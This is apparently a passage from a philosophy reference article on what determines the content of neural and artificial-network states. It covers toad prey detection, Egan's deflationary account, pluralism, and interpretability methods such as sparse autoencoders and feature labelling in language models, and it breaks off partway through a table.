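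In 1992, Paul Pietroski devised an example to show that basing content on success can take it too far from what an animal detects. Imaginary creatures called kimus evolve a tendency to approach red things. This leads them to climb hills towards the red sun, which keeps them away from the snorfs, predators that hunt in the valleys. If content depends on success, the state behind this tendency seems to mean something like *no snorfs this way*, though the kimus have never perceived a snorf and could not recognise one. Pietroski thinks it obviously means *red*.

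Papineau replies that we imagine the kimus with vision like ours, which can guide many kinds of behaviour. If their state helped them find apples and avoid blood as well as climb hills, the condition common to all these successes might well be redness. If it only leads them away from snorfs, he finds it natural enough to say that it represents the danger. Shea gives our intuitions about such cases little weight. He accepts that a state can represent something that plays no part in causing it, as long as the correlation between them explains the animal's success.

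This reply seems fair for the kimus, but it means that a state's content can change when the animal finds a new use for it, even if what the animal can detect stays the same. Neander's theory avoids this result because it bases content on response functions, which concern how the sensory system produces the state.

### One toad and a strip of cardboard

The table shows what each theory implies when a strip of cardboard activates a healthy toad's T5(2) cells, and when the distasteful red earthworm does. The contents listed for the user-based theories extend their proponents' claims about frogs and flies to toads.

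| Theory | What the firing means | Is it an error with cardboard? | Is it an error with the red earthworm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neander | a small elongated object is moving along its longest axis | no | no |
| Millikan | food is there | yes | yes |
| Papineau | prey is there | yes | probably not |
| Shea | a worm, or a nutritious crawling thing, is there | yes | no definite answer |

All four theories give the firing a distal content, so the cardboard raises only the property problem. On every theory in the table, firing in response to a worm-like pattern of light with no object behind it would be an error.

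In 1995, Neander argued that there is no error, since nothing inside the toad has gone wrong. Her opponents deny that an error needs an internal fault. Shea holds that functions that extend into the world can fail because of conditions in the world, and Papineau thinks that Neander arrived at the wrong content because she assumed they cannot.

Shea also argues that the contents Neander assigns are poor at explaining failure. If a toad moves to a place full of small moving things that are not food, it will do badly, and Shea would say this is because it keeps misrepresenting them. Neander can reply that the toad correctly perceives small moving objects and snaps at them, as its ancestors did, but that in the new place such objects are not food. This explanation needs one more fact about the toad's surroundings, but it does not seem worse.

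### What the scientists' explanations support

In *Naturalising Representational Content*, Shea recommends testing theories of content on models that psychologists and neuroscientists already use successfully. Both sides have done so.

Neander's evidence is Ewert's account of how cells in the toad's brain respond to size, shape and direction of motion. Work on the visual cortex can seem to support her. Artiga and Sebastián note that many neuroscientists follow David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's 1959 method and take a cell in early vision to represent the stimulus most likely to produce a strong response.

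Shea replies that a strong correlation is good evidence of what a system has evolved or learned to track, but that the strength of the correlation does not give the state its content. He points out that the toad researchers wanted to explain how toads track *prey* well enough to survive. To ask how an animal detects something, we have to distinguish what the animal represents from the signs it uses to detect it.

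Shea's own evidence includes the ability of people and animals to compare the numbers of things in two collections. In some experiments, an animal gets a larger reward for choosing the more numerous collection. Its inner states correlate with number, but also with the total surface area of the objects and with earlier states in the visual system. Only the correlation with number directly explains why the animal chooses well across collections of different kinds. But what the states represent depends on what the ability is for. Shea thinks that if a fish used the same mechanism only to follow the larger shoal, the state might represent the number of other fish, not number in general.

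He also agrees with Neander that human vision represents features such as size and shape on the way to recognising a fly. Each of these states contributes to many kinds of behaviour, so no single kind of prey explains why it is useful. He denies only that the toad's prey-catching mechanism, at least in the simplified form that philosophers discuss, has separate steps of this kind.

More recent critics of Shea's book have questioned whether scientists care about success as much as his theory requires. Scientists can explain a good deal without it. For example, we can learn how the toad's circuit works from Ewert's findings about moving squares, whether or not the toad ever gets food.

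## Views on which the theorist chooses the content

Neander and Shea both use successful science to determine what a state in a toad's brain is about. Frances Egan, a philosopher of cognitive science, doubts that the science contains an answer. In her view, scientists describe a state as being about a fly, an edge or a retinal pattern depending on what they want to explain. *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation* (Egan 2020) applies this to the dispute over the frog. Someone who wants to explain the frog's place in its environment will probably say that its state means *fly*, while someone who wants to explain how its visual system works may prefer *small dark moving thing*. On her view, the state has no single true content for either of them to discover.

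### The theory and the gloss

Egan starts from an adding machine. To see that it adds, we group its physical states into types, such as all the voltages within a certain range, and assign a number to each type. The machine adds if the states for any two numbers, such as 2 and 3, cause it to go into the state for their sum, 5. Egan is a realist about the types, or vehicles, which have their effects whatever anyone thinks about them. She calls the numbers their *mathematical content*.

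In a theory of how an animal sees, the core is what Egan calls the *theory proper*. It specifies the mathematical function that some part of the brain computes, and the structures and steps that carry out the computation. The theory also has an *ecological component*, which covers facts about the animal's normal surroundings, such as which inner states usually accompany which objects. Egan thinks the two together are enough to explain why the animal succeeds at a task and why it sometimes fails.

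Egan calls edges, flies and dogs *cognitive content*. They belong to an *intentional gloss*, an informal description that accompanies the theory. We need the gloss because we describe the ability we want to explain in terms of such objects. We ask how an animal sees what is where, and a theory that mentioned only functions and cells would not obviously answer that question. A gloss can also stand in for a part of the theory that scientists have not yet worked out.

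### One cell under three descriptions

The main example in Egan's *How to Think about Mental Content* (2014) comes from David Marr's theory of vision. Marr held that an early stage of vision computes a function called the Laplacian of a Gaussian. Roughly, this stage blurs the retinal image to remove noise, then measures how the slope of light intensity changes across the image.

Suppose that, after the blurring, the intensities at eight points in a row are 10, 10, 10, 12, 16, 18, 18 and 18. For each of the middle six points, we add the values on either side and subtract twice the point's own value. The results are 0, 2, 2, −2, −2 and 0. The sign changes between the fourth and fifth points, where the light increases most steeply, from 12 to 16. Marr and Ellen Hildreth used such sign changes, or *zero-crossings*, to find edges.

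There are three ways to describe a cell that fires when there is a zero-crossing at a certain place in the image.

| Description of the cell | What it explains | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| It responds to zero-crossings in the output of a filter | how the cell's firing depends on its input, in any surroundings | how the firing helps the animal |
| It detects sharp changes in light intensity | what later stages of vision can learn about the light from the cell | what in the scene produced the change |
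| It detects the edges of objects | how the animal manages to walk round a table | why shadows and painted lines also make the cell fire |

The mathematical description would still be true if the same mechanism were part of an ear, or of a brain in a vat. It doesn't explain seeing until we add that, in our surroundings, sharp changes in light intensity that appear in the same place at several degrees of blur usually come from something physically important, such as the boundary of an object. This fact belongs to the ecological component of the theory.

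Suppose a shadow falls across a plain white table and the cell fires. The filter has computed its function as usual, and there is a sharp change in the light, so the cell has made a mistake only under the third description. On Egan's view, a mechanism misrepresents only relative to a task, which here is seeing what is where.

Egan also explains why a theorist might prefer a proximal description. One structure in Marr's theory can result from a change in depth, surface orientation, illumination or reflectance. If the list of causes gets too long to be useful, the theorist may say only that the structure represents a discontinuity in the image. Schulte also counted a long list of causes against a candidate content, but he thought it made the candidate less natural, whereas Egan thinks it just makes the explanation harder to follow.

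She illustrates this with an imaginary planet where light behaves differently. The animals there have a mechanism exactly like ours, but its states accompany shadows instead of edges, and tracking shadows helps them see. A textbook for both planets could describe the mechanism as representing *edgedows*, a term that covers edges and shadows. This content is distal and as scientifically respectable as *edge*. But readers on Earth would need an appendix explaining how the mechanism helps them see a table, so the book would sell badly.

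### Dennett, Coelho Mollo and pluralism

Daniel Dennett's view is close to Egan's in some ways. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he held that people have whatever beliefs we must attribute to them to predict their behaviour best, and that there is no further fact about what their states mean. This standard usually favours distal contents. If we take a woman to believe that there is a friendly dog in front of her, we can predict that she will bend down and hold out her hand, whereas we can predict very little from a belief about her retina. When two interpretations predict equally well, Dennett thinks that neither is the true one.

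Egan denies that her view is a version of Dennett's. Dennett starts from the behaviour of the whole person, while Egan's theory proper describes structures inside the brain. These structures have their causal roles independently of any interpretation, and only their content depends on the theorist.

Dimitri Coelho Mollo tries to stay closer to realism. *Deflationary Realism* (Coelho Mollo 2020) argues that scientists model the brain on our use of public representations, such as maps and sentences. This involves *idealisation*, as when a physicist treats a slope as frictionless, so we might expect some mismatches between the model and the brain. People agree on what the symbols on a map stand for, but no agreement settles whether a cell stands for an edge or a change in the light. The demand for exactly one content might therefore come from the model and not from the brain. The blog comment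 *From Explanatory Success to Cautious Realism* similarly recommends realism about cognitive representations, on the ground that the idealised models still capture central features of how cognition works.

A pluralist would say the cell has several contents, perhaps both the change in light and the edge. Collier holds that the toad's firing covaries by function with both a moving object and food. This view is pluralist about properties, and one could extend it to links in a causal chain. Egan says that different content ascriptions serve different purposes, but a pluralist holds that the state has all of its contents even if nobody ascribes them.

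The pluralist has to keep the contents separate. The shadow would make the single content *intensity change and edge* false and the single content *intensity change or edge* true. With two separate contents, the cell is right about the light and wrong about the object, which seems a fair description of what happened. The pluralist also has to decide which links count. If every reliable causal link does, the result is the crude causal theory, and the cell is about photons as well. If only the links that feature in a good explanation count, the pluralist has to answer Egan's question of what the explanation is for.

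### Can the theorist be wrong about the content?

None of these views allows a theorist to choose just any content. Egan's example is someone who interprets the states of a system as representing stock prices. That interpretation is unjustified unless the states track the prices, which would require a causal connection between the two. The system must also use the states in a way that contributes to the ability the theorist is explaining. A theorist who claims that a cell detects edges is wrong if the cell responds to overall brightness instead.

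Dennett's interpreter is wrong if a rival interpretation predicts behaviour better, and Coelho Mollo's modeller is presumably wrong if the model fits the brain badly. But several candidate contents can pass these tests, and then a theorist choosing between them can be wrong only about which one suits the purpose. A pluralist can be wrong by leaving out one of the state's contents.

Orlandi (2026), in a review of Egan's *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025), objects that Egan's conclusion does not follow from the existence of several candidate contents. The toad's neurons may represent something that does not depend on our interests, even if we cannot specify exactly what it is. Shea already takes this position, since he says there is no fact about whether the frog's state means *fly* or *flying nutritious object*. Egan also points out that the same mechanism could have had a different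 content in another system. Orlandi replies that a barometer can serve as an altimeter or a tyre gauge, depending on what it measures and where.

Indeterminacy of Shea's kind is easier to accept than indeterminacy about distality. His two candidates are properties of one insect, and in most ordinary cases the frog is mistaken on both or on neither. If the cell's content were indeterminate between the light and the edge, then whenever the cell responded to a shadow, there would be no answer to whether it was mistaken.

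Egan's view also has an awkward consequence for frogs that lived before anyone studied them. Some presumably snapped at things that were not food, and we would ordinarily say that they had made mistakes. Egan could reply that, with or without an interpreter, these frogs caught nothing to eat and their neurons fired without the usual cause. She would deny only that, apart from any gloss, the frogs had *misrepresented* something. Her denial is easier to believe about a frog than about a person who mistakes a fox for a dog.

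### Does chosen content explain behaviour?

Dretske wanted a state's content to help explain what the state does, but Egan rejects this requirement. In her view, an animal walks round a table because light from the table's border produces a sharp change in intensity, the filter's output changes sign there, and later processes use this to guide the animal's steps. We can add that such changes usually come from borders. Saying that the cell represents an edge highlights part of this causal story but does not add another cause.

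A realist can point out that the story already mentions the border. Shea would say that the cell represents edges because the correlation between its firing and edges directly explains the animal's success. Egan can accept the correlation, since it belongs to the ecological component, but she thinks it doesn't settle the content, because which correlations are relevant depends partly on the theorist's aims.

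In the comments on Egan's 2026 Brains Blog precis of *Deflating Mental Representation*, a reader asked how a theorist could select the relevant correlations without already interpreting the states. Egan replied that the theorist starts from an ability and looks for the distal properties that correlate with its successful exercise, which takes no interpretation. This answers the question, but it also helps Shea. If it is a matter of fact which properties correlate with success, he can use that fact to select the edge, rather than the change in the light, as the content.

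Other deflationists think a less demanding notion can replace content. According to UC Irvine's *Deflationist Cognitive Science* (2024), the philosopher Sanchez Gomez argues that computational explanations need only indication, or carrying information. A state can indicate both a change in the light and an edge, so we never have to choose between them in explanations of this kind.

In *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, Heemskerk (2025) argues that content sometimes meets Egan's own standard for belonging to the theory proper. As he reconstructs it, scientists must use the content to distinguish one type of state from another, and a natural relation, not the theorist's convenience, must determine it. He takes the first condition to require that changing the content would change what the system does or how it does it. Replacing *edge* with *edgedow* in a textbook would change neither, so this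 example fails the test. But Heemskerk argues that the contents assigned in Chang and Tsao's 2017 study of face recognition meet both conditions, because what the brain can discriminate and decode limits the contents we can assign.

If he is right, a researcher cannot say that cells represent faces merely because *face* is more familiar than *two dots above a curved line*. Appealing to what the brain can decode helps less with the distality problem, since something else must still rule out nearer causes, such as activity in the thalamus.

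William Bechtel objected that Egan misdescribes neuroscience. After researchers discovered place cells in the rat's hippocampus, which fire when the rat is in a particular place, they asked what these and related cells represent. Bechtel holds that the goal of the research was to answer that question. Egan replies that the achievement was to discover what the cells respond to and how they help to control behaviour. Michael Rescorla made a similar objection about Bayesian models of perception, which describe perceptual states as estimates of things such as the shapes of objects. Egan answers that these models do not yet specify the inner structures that carry out the calculations, so we cannot tell whether content plays an essential part in them.

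### Is the theory itself free of content?

Egan's view depends on separating the theory from the gloss, and two objections concern whether she can. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, argue that neuroscientists cannot identify vehicles without assigning content. Neuroscientists look for a signal that correlates with something, such as a feature of a stimulus, and provisionally treat the signal as representing it. They may then change their view of what the signal is, for instance from a cell's firing rate to the timing of its firing. Mace and Roskies think it disingenuous to place content outside the theory if it is so important in finding the vehicles.

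In *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, Egan answers that the feature of the stimulus is one of the "objective determinants of content", not the content itself. The feature's correlation with the signal is part of the theory. She accepts that a provisional content can guide research, but denies that this makes it essential to the vehicle. Her denial seems right, since a wrong guess can also lead a scientist to a discovery, but it doesn't show that the finished theory could do without content.

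Shagrir raises a harder problem in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*. An electronic gate might have a high output voltage when at least one of its two inputs is high, and a low output voltage otherwise. If high voltage means *true*, the gate computes OR. If low voltage means *true*, the output is true only when both inputs are, so the same gate computes AND.

Shagrir imagines connecting the gate to sensors on the left and right sides of a mechanical arm's grasping surface. In one arrangement, high voltage signals pressure, so the output is high when there is pressure on at least one side. In another, low voltage signals pressure, and the output is low only when there is pressure on both sides. The gate is the same in both, but OR explains how the arm moves in the first and AND explains it in the second. Shagrir concludes that what the voltages represent helps determine which function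 the gate computes. If he is right and that content is a gloss, then part of Egan's theory proper is a gloss too.

Egan could reply that the pairing of a particular voltage with pressure is a causal fact about the sensors, and that she can include it in the theory without mentioning content. But then the mathematical function depends on what is outside the gate, and she has claimed that a mechanism's mathematical description stays the same in any environment.

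### Why the distal gloss is usually more useful

If Egan is right, no fact makes the state D about the dog rather than the retinal pattern, so theories that look for one will fail. Egan thinks nearly everyone still describes D as being about the dog because this distal description makes it easier to explain how an organism deals successfully with its surroundings.

The usefulness of saying that the state is about the dog depends on facts about the person and the dog. She keeps heading for the same animal while the pattern on her retina changes, and whether she manages to pat it depends on the dog. Schulte's theory relies on facts like the first and Shea's on facts like the second. Schulte and Shea think such facts make the state about the dog, whereas Egan thinks they make it convenient to say so.

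The theorist may therefore have less choice than Egan suggests, because the theorist chooses the question but the facts largely determine the answer. If we ask how the person manages to pat the dog, the facts favour *dog*. If we ask why she sees an animal where there is only a pattern of shadows, the retinal pattern becomes important. A realist will say that the first question is special because it concerns what the perception is for, and Egan will reply that caring about what it is for is another of our interests.

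Choosing a gloss also requires a purpose, and purposes are about things too. Mace and Roskies ask whether scientists should also study the practice of assigning glosses, and whether a pragmatic account could explain it completely. Egan would presumably reply that a theory of the scientist's brain would again describe causes and functions, and would have its own gloss.

Chirimuuta, in *A "Left Sellarsian" Response to a "Right Sellarsian" Proposal*, doubts that this tells us anything about meaning in general. She argues that if scientific explanations cite only causes, it is no discovery that they leave out meaning, and no reason to think our ordinary thoughts lack content of their own. We could then agree with Egan about cells in the visual system and still hold that a person who sees a dog is thinking about the dog, whatever a scientist chooses to say about her brain. But that would not explain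 why her thought is about the dog, which is what the causal theorists wanted to know.

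## The causal chain behind a feature in a trained network

Researchers who study artificial neural networks also assign contents to inner states. They may call part of an image classifier a dog detector, although the network only receives numbers from a camera. Egan would regard the name as a gloss on the network's mathematics. Anyone who takes it literally has to explain why the state is about dogs and not the numbers.

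### What a feature is and how researchers find one

A neural network turns a list of numbers into another list, layer by layer, using weights that training has adjusted. A layer's output for one input is an *activation vector*, and each position in that list is a *unit*. A *feature* is a unit, or a direction in the space of these vectors, that researchers treat as one variable and label.

Suppose a layer has two units and a picture gives them the values 3 and 4. If the feature is the first unit, its value is 3. If the feature is the direction (0.6, 0.8), its value is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. For a second picture, which gives the units the values 4 and −3, the value of the same direction is 0. A layer has infinitely many directions, so researchers need a way to find the ones worth labelling.

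The simplest way to find features is to look at single units, but one unit often responds to several unrelated things. Another method is to choose a property of the input in advance and train a *probe*, a simple classifier, to predict it from the activation vector. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites Gurnee and Tegmark, who found that probes using simple weighted sums could recover facts about space and time from the language model Llama-2. If a probe succeeds, the vector carries information about the property, but the network may not use it.

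Looking for directions also involves assumptions. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) lists several, including that a concept has a single direction, that this direction stays the same across contexts, and that it belongs to one layer. Other researchers have criticised these assumptions.

A common way to find features without choosing a property first is to use a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network trained on the activation vectors of the first. It converts each vector into a much longer list of numbers, called *latents*, and then rebuilds the vector from them. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises activity among the latents, so only a few are active for any input. Each latent adds its own direction to the rebuilt vector, and researchers treat the latents as features.

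The sparsity penalty can produce misleading features. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of punctuation. Suppose *punctuation mark* and *comma* are perpendicular directions of length 1, and the activation vector for a comma is their sum. The autoencoder could rebuild this vector with two latents, each with the value 1, for a total activity of 2. It could also rebuild the same vector with one latent that points along the sum and has the value √2, or about 1.41. The second option has fewer active latents and less total activity, so the penalty favors it.

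In *feature absorption*, the latent for punctuation marks does not activate at commas because a separate latent for commas activates instead. In *feature splitting*, there are separate latents for commas and question marks but none for punctuation in general. *C²R* (2026) proves, for a case with two latents, that both usual forms of the sparsity penalty are strictly lower for splitting and absorption than for the ideal solution when the activation vector is reconstructed equally well.

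An autoencoder may also fail to break features down far enough. For example, it may have a latent for red triangles but none for *red* or *triangle*. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that a single latent is often close to a mixture of a few more basic "meta-latents". *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports that an autoencoder mixes correlated features if researchers allow it too few active latents.

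These limits matter for theories of content because they make it hard to tell when a network has misrepresented something. When a latent labelled *dog* does not activate on a picture of a poodle, the network may have missed the poodle, but the label may be too broad, or the autoencoder may have learned a separate latent for poodles. We have to identify a state before we can ask what it is about, which was never a difficulty with the toad's T5(2) cells.

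### Two chains

The table below compares the causal chain behind a feature in an image classifier with the one behind a feature in a text model, a network that predicts how a text continues.

| Image classifier | Text model |
|---|---|
| an object, such as a dog | an event, such as a dog's getting loose |
| light from the object | a writer who learns of the event |
| a camera | a text |
| pixels | tokens |
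| earlier layers | earlier layers |
| the feature | the feature |

The causal chain for the image classifier is much like the one for the eye, with the pixels in place of the retinal pattern. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, gives the network 150,528 numbers, which in an ordinary classifier completely determine the value of every feature. The pixels therefore screen off the dog exactly, whereas in a brain the activity of other cells may also affect the result.

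The causal chain behind an image usually includes a person who chose what to photograph. But the light would have reached the camera in the same way whatever the photographer thought the animal was, so a photographer who mistakes a fox for a dog still gets a picture of a fox.

Suppose Anna sees an animal at dusk and posts, "There's a dog loose on Mill Road." A text model receives her message as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, each with its own number. If the model has a feature that responds to reports of dogs, the feature becomes active whether Anna was right, mistaken or lying.

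| What happened | Was a dog there? | Did Anna believe it? | Did she write it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She saw a dog | yes | yes | yes |
| She took a fox for a dog | no | yes | yes |
| She invented the dog | no | no | yes |

If the feature means that a dog is there, it is wrong in the second and third cases. If it means that the writer believes this, it is wrong only in the third. If it means that the text contains a report of a dog, it is right every time. The writer's belief is therefore a candidate content for the text model's feature but not for the image classifier's.

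Anna's belief also has a content of its own. Text may therefore seem an easier case than images, because the word "dog" already means *dog*, while no convention gives a meaning to an arrangement of pixels. A theory of content can rely on that meaning without being circular, provided that something else explains what Anna's beliefs and words are about. The 2025 version of *The Vector Grounding Problem*, by Coelho Mollo and the philosopher Raphaël Millière, allows for this by distinguishing basic representations, whose content doesn't derive from other meaningful states, from non-basic ones, whose content partly does. It counts the states of text models as non-basic.

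However, the meaning of Anna's message does not determine what a state caused by it is about. A neighbour who reads it may come to believe that a dog is loose, while a moderator who sorts messages by topic may record that the message is about a dog. If the animal was a fox, the neighbour's belief is false but the moderator's record is still correct. The same message caused both states, but they lead to different actions, since only the neighbour calls her cat indoors.

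Text also limits how much of the world can reach the network. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) calls two states of the world *linguistically equivalent* if no text can distinguish them. In symbols, w₁ and w₂ are equivalent if, for every sequence of tokens c,

P(next token | c, w₁) = P(next token | c, w₂).

If nothing anyone writes depends on whether Anna's dog has an odd or an even number of hairs, a model trained only on text has no feature that tracks the difference. This limits how fine-grained a feature's content can be, but it does not settle whether the feature is about the dog, Anna's belief or the message. The writer may also be another model, because later models are trained on text that earlier ones produced. A theory that relies on the writer's beliefs then needs an account of what the writing model's states are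 about.

### Labels from inputs and labels from outputs

A large autoencoder can have far more latents than people could label by hand, so researchers usually have a language model write the labels. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) compares labels based on what activates a feature with labels based on how the feature affects the model's output.

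The usual method, which they call MaxAct, collects the passages that activate a feature most strongly and asks a language model what they have in common. Their two alternatives start from the model's output. *VocabProj* uses the matrix W that the model itself uses to turn an activation vector into a score for every token. If v is the feature's direction, the scores are

W × LayerNorm(v),

where LayerNorm is a rescaling step. The highest and lowest scores show which tokens the feature promotes and suppresses. *TokenChange* fixes the feature at a high value while the model processes 32 random passages, and records which tokens' scores change most. In both methods a language model then turns the list of tokens into a label.

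They sampled 12,160 features from four openly available models: GPT-2 small, Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B and a version of Llama-3.1 8B tuned to follow instructions. In the last model the features were single units, and in the others they were latents. Each label faced two tests:

1. **Input test.** A language model read the label and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The label passed if the first five activated it more on average.
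2. **Output test.** The researchers fixed the feature at high values while the model continued three open-ended prompts, and did the same with two other features chosen at random. A language model then had to pick out the set of texts that matched the label. Guessing would succeed a third of the time.

MaxAct labels generally did better on the input test, and the other two kinds did better on the output test, often by up to 15 to 30 per cent. Labels that combined all three methods did best on both tests, with one exception. The researchers acknowledge that the output test was noisy, and the models are small by current standards. The input test is also easy to pass, because a label counts as correct even if the first five sentences activate the feature only slightly more than the others.

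The researchers also compared the MaxAct and VocabProj labels of 100 latents by hand, using only labels that had passed both tests. The two labels were similar for 41 latents and had no clear relation for 13. For 23, the output-based VocabProj label was a more general version of the MaxAct label. For the other 23, the two labels described different aspects of the feature that made sense together. For example, sentences about competition in business activate one feature that promotes words about war. Together, its labels suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

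Labels based on inputs also depend on which inputs researchers try. In some autoencoders for Gemma-2, up to 29 per cent of the latents were "dead", meaning that nothing in the dataset had activated them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used the output-based methods to write new prompts for a sample of dead latents. The prompts activated 62 per cent of those from the *residual stream*, the vector that each layer reads and adds to, but only 9.1 per cent of those from the MLP layers, one kind of layer that adds to it.

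The two kinds of label loosely match two kinds of theory. Neander looks at what a state responds to, and Millikan at what happens as a result. In the business example, one approach gives *competition* and the other gives *war*. The labels differ, but either could be about events in the world or about words.

Neither the input test nor the output test can settle whether a feature represents dogs or text about dogs. Suppose one researcher labels a feature *dogs* and another labels it *text about dogs*. A language model asked for sentences that fit the first label would write much the same sentences for the second, so the labels would pass or fail the input test together. They would also get the same result on the output test, because a judge looking for dogs in a set of texts will choose the set that is about dogs. Passing both tests is good evidence that the feature has to do with dogs, but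 it does not solve the distality problem.

### What a realist needs beyond the label

For a deflationist such as Egan, a label is a gloss that serves some purpose, and there's nothing more to find out. Gur-Arieh and colleagues' advice fits this view. They recommend output-based labels to a researcher who wants to steer a model, that is, to change its output by changing a feature. A researcher who wants to know which documents activate the same feature would do better with MaxAct. Neither researcher has to decide whether *dogs* or *text about dogs* is the true content.

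A realist has to show that the feature's content does not depend on such purposes. The 2025 version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* lists what most philosophers of cognitive science require of a representation. The state must carry information about something, the system must use the state because it carries that information, and the state must have the function of carrying it. An input-based label is evidence only that the feature carries information, and an output-based label shows that the feature has effects. Neither shows that the feature has those effects because of the information it carries.

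Harding proposed a similar test for language processing in 2023. *Representation in large language models* (2025) reports that the test considers what information activations carry and what effects they have in a particular task. To represent a property, activations must also be able to misrepresent it. Harding wants to explain a model's successes by representation and its failures by misrepresentation.

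Dependence on a task is useful in Anna's case. Activating the feature for her invented dog helps the model sort messages by topic, but leads to a mistake if the task is to say which streets have dogs in them. But if the same feature serves both tasks, it seems to mean *text about a dog* in one and *a dog is there* in the other. A deflationist will reply that whoever chose the task has chosen the feature's content.

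*Representation in large language models* rejects both the task requirement and the misrepresentation requirement. It argues that tying content to tasks makes claims about representation much less general, and that a mostly inaccurate representation can still lead to success. Vervet monkeys' eagle calls are an example of such a representation, but Papineau still counts their false alarms as misrepresentations.

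### Are a text model's states about the world or about text?

In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023, revised for publication in 2026), Coelho Mollo and Millière make the most developed case that a network's states can be about the world. They argue that even the states of a model trained only on text can be about things outside text, independently of how people interpret them, if they meet two conditions. The states must carry information about the world through causal connections, and some process of selection must have given them the function of carrying it.

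For the first condition, they argue that the world shapes text because people who live in the world write it. Most people have never been near enriched uranium and know of it only from others, yet their thoughts are about uranium. On this view, text models are a further link in the same chain of testimony.

The comparison shows that a state isn't about words just because its causal chain runs through other people's words. Nobody thinks that a layperson's thoughts about uranium are about textbooks. But the layperson has seen and touched metals, and can use that experience to understand what the textbook describes. In a 2026 summary of the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that a text model's complete dependence on other people makes it substantially different from the biological case. The layperson can also act on what she reads, such as by keeping away from a reactor, and that may be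 why we take her thought to be about uranium.

A model's inner states may be similar in structure to the world, but this may not be enough to show what they are about. In a 2022 study, Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3 the computer codes for some colours, and it gave good answers for related colours that were not in the examples. This suggests that the model's vectors for colour words stand in much the same relations to one another as the colours do. Coelho Mollo and Millière do not think that such a match is enough for content, because some mapping can easily be found between any two sets of things. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* similarly warns that models can have similar internal structures while responding to different properties of the input.

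If red is closer to orange than to green, people presumably judge it to be closer, and they may use the words "red" and "orange" in more similar ways. The network's vectors would then mirror the colours, the judgments and the patterns of words at once, so the resemblance alone would not settle which link in the causal chain the vectors represent. The same problem arises for Neander's analogs, which resemble both objects and their retinal images.

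Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore need their second condition to favour content about the world. Their main evidence that it does is fine-tuning, in which people rank a model's answers by standards that include accuracy. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects that this selection gets its connection with the world from the people who do the ranking. A frog whose detector fires at shadows goes hungry whatever anyone thinks, but a model's false answer is not marked down if the person ranking the answers also believes it. On this view, people's beliefs stand between the world and the network twice, when someone writes the text and when someone judges the answer.

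Cojocariu holds that grounding, the connection between a mind and the world, comes from an organism's experience and needs no representation. A causal theorist can take the objection seriously without accepting this. People who rank answers reward whatever they judge to be true, so *people think that a dog is there* explains a high ranking at least as well as *a dog is there*. The objection does not rule out that training could favour accuracy in some other way.

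Surprisingly, Coelho Mollo and Millière don't discuss the distality problem directly. In a note to the 2025 version, they describe worries about whether content is determinate as misguided once we treat theories of content as scientific explanations. Yet their argument depends on which link in the causal chain a state represents. They hold that a model that receives pixels needs the right learning history to represent more than patterns in pixel space. If there were no fact about whether a state is about the dog or the pixels, a learning history could not make it about the dog rather than the pixels.

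Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest, more tentatively, that predicting text may be enough in a closed domain such as a board game. Othello-GPT, a network trained only on written records of Othello moves, develops inner states that match the position on the board, which they regard as part of the world of the game, not of language. But the written moves completely determine the position, so a state that tracks the board also tracks what the record implies. The actual position differs from the one the record implies only if someone records a move wrongly. The network would then presumably follow the record, because the record is its only input.

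Some philosophers deny that a model's states have any content of their own. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that even a rich internal model of the world gets its significance entirely from human interpretation, because it is "a representation without a practice". *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) considers the reply that a word can get its meaning from its role in reasoning, as "and" might from the rule that lets us infer "A and B" from A and B. It answers that a model following this pattern expresses conjunction only if what fills the places of A and B already has content. Coelho Mollo and Millière, by contrast, think that logical words may be the one case where structure is enough for meaning. Even if they are right, this would not explain how *dog* gets its meaning, because *dog*, unlike "and", refers to something at the far end of a causal chain.

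Following Shea, *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) holds that a language model's states can acquire content once the model interacts with its surroundings and feedback stabilises the behaviour that works. On this view, content does not depend on what people say about the model, though feedback from a conversation and feedback from a robot's arm may tie that content to different links in the causal chain.

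*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what grounding achieves if it is not evidence that a model understands language. Coelho Mollo and Millière treat grounding and understanding as separate questions, which seems right, since the firing of a toad's T5(2) cells can be about a worm even if the toad understands nothing about worms.

A state might also be about the text without being about particular words. In *Representation in LLMs*, Mallory assumes that networks come to represent either their training data or more general features of that data, and argues that one network may contain several kinds of representation. If so, the features of a text model could differ in what they are about. Some could be about spelling, others about the topic of a passage, and others, perhaps, about the dogs that people write about.

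In their 2026 summary, Coelho Mollo and Millière also raise the possibility that a model's contents are partly "alien", because training selects for prediction and reward rather than for what matters to an animal. The feature that responds to Anna's message might then track something we have no word for, some mixture of what happens, what writers tend to notice and how they usually describe it, rather than dogs or messages about dogs.

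## Testing network features by variation and intervention

Researchers can run a network on any input they choose and then run it again with one part switched off, which nobody can do with a toad. Such experiments might show whether a feature is about dogs, pictures of dogs or something we have no word for. But whatever they find, one candidate content will match the feature perfectly, namely the set of inputs that activate it.

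### The inputs that activate a feature

In ordinary use a trained network always gives a feature the same value for the same input. For example, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, give the latents of a standard sparse autoencoder as

σ(W × x + b),

where x is the activation vector, W and b are numbers that training has fixed, and σ is a simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The input and the network's weights determine x. Let S be the set of all inputs that raise the feature above some threshold. The feature is then active exactly when the input belongs to S.

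Suppose a feature is active on 100 of 1,000 pictures, 90 of dogs and 10 of foxes. It is inactive on another 30 pictures of dogs.

| Measure | A dog is in the picture | The picture belongs to S |
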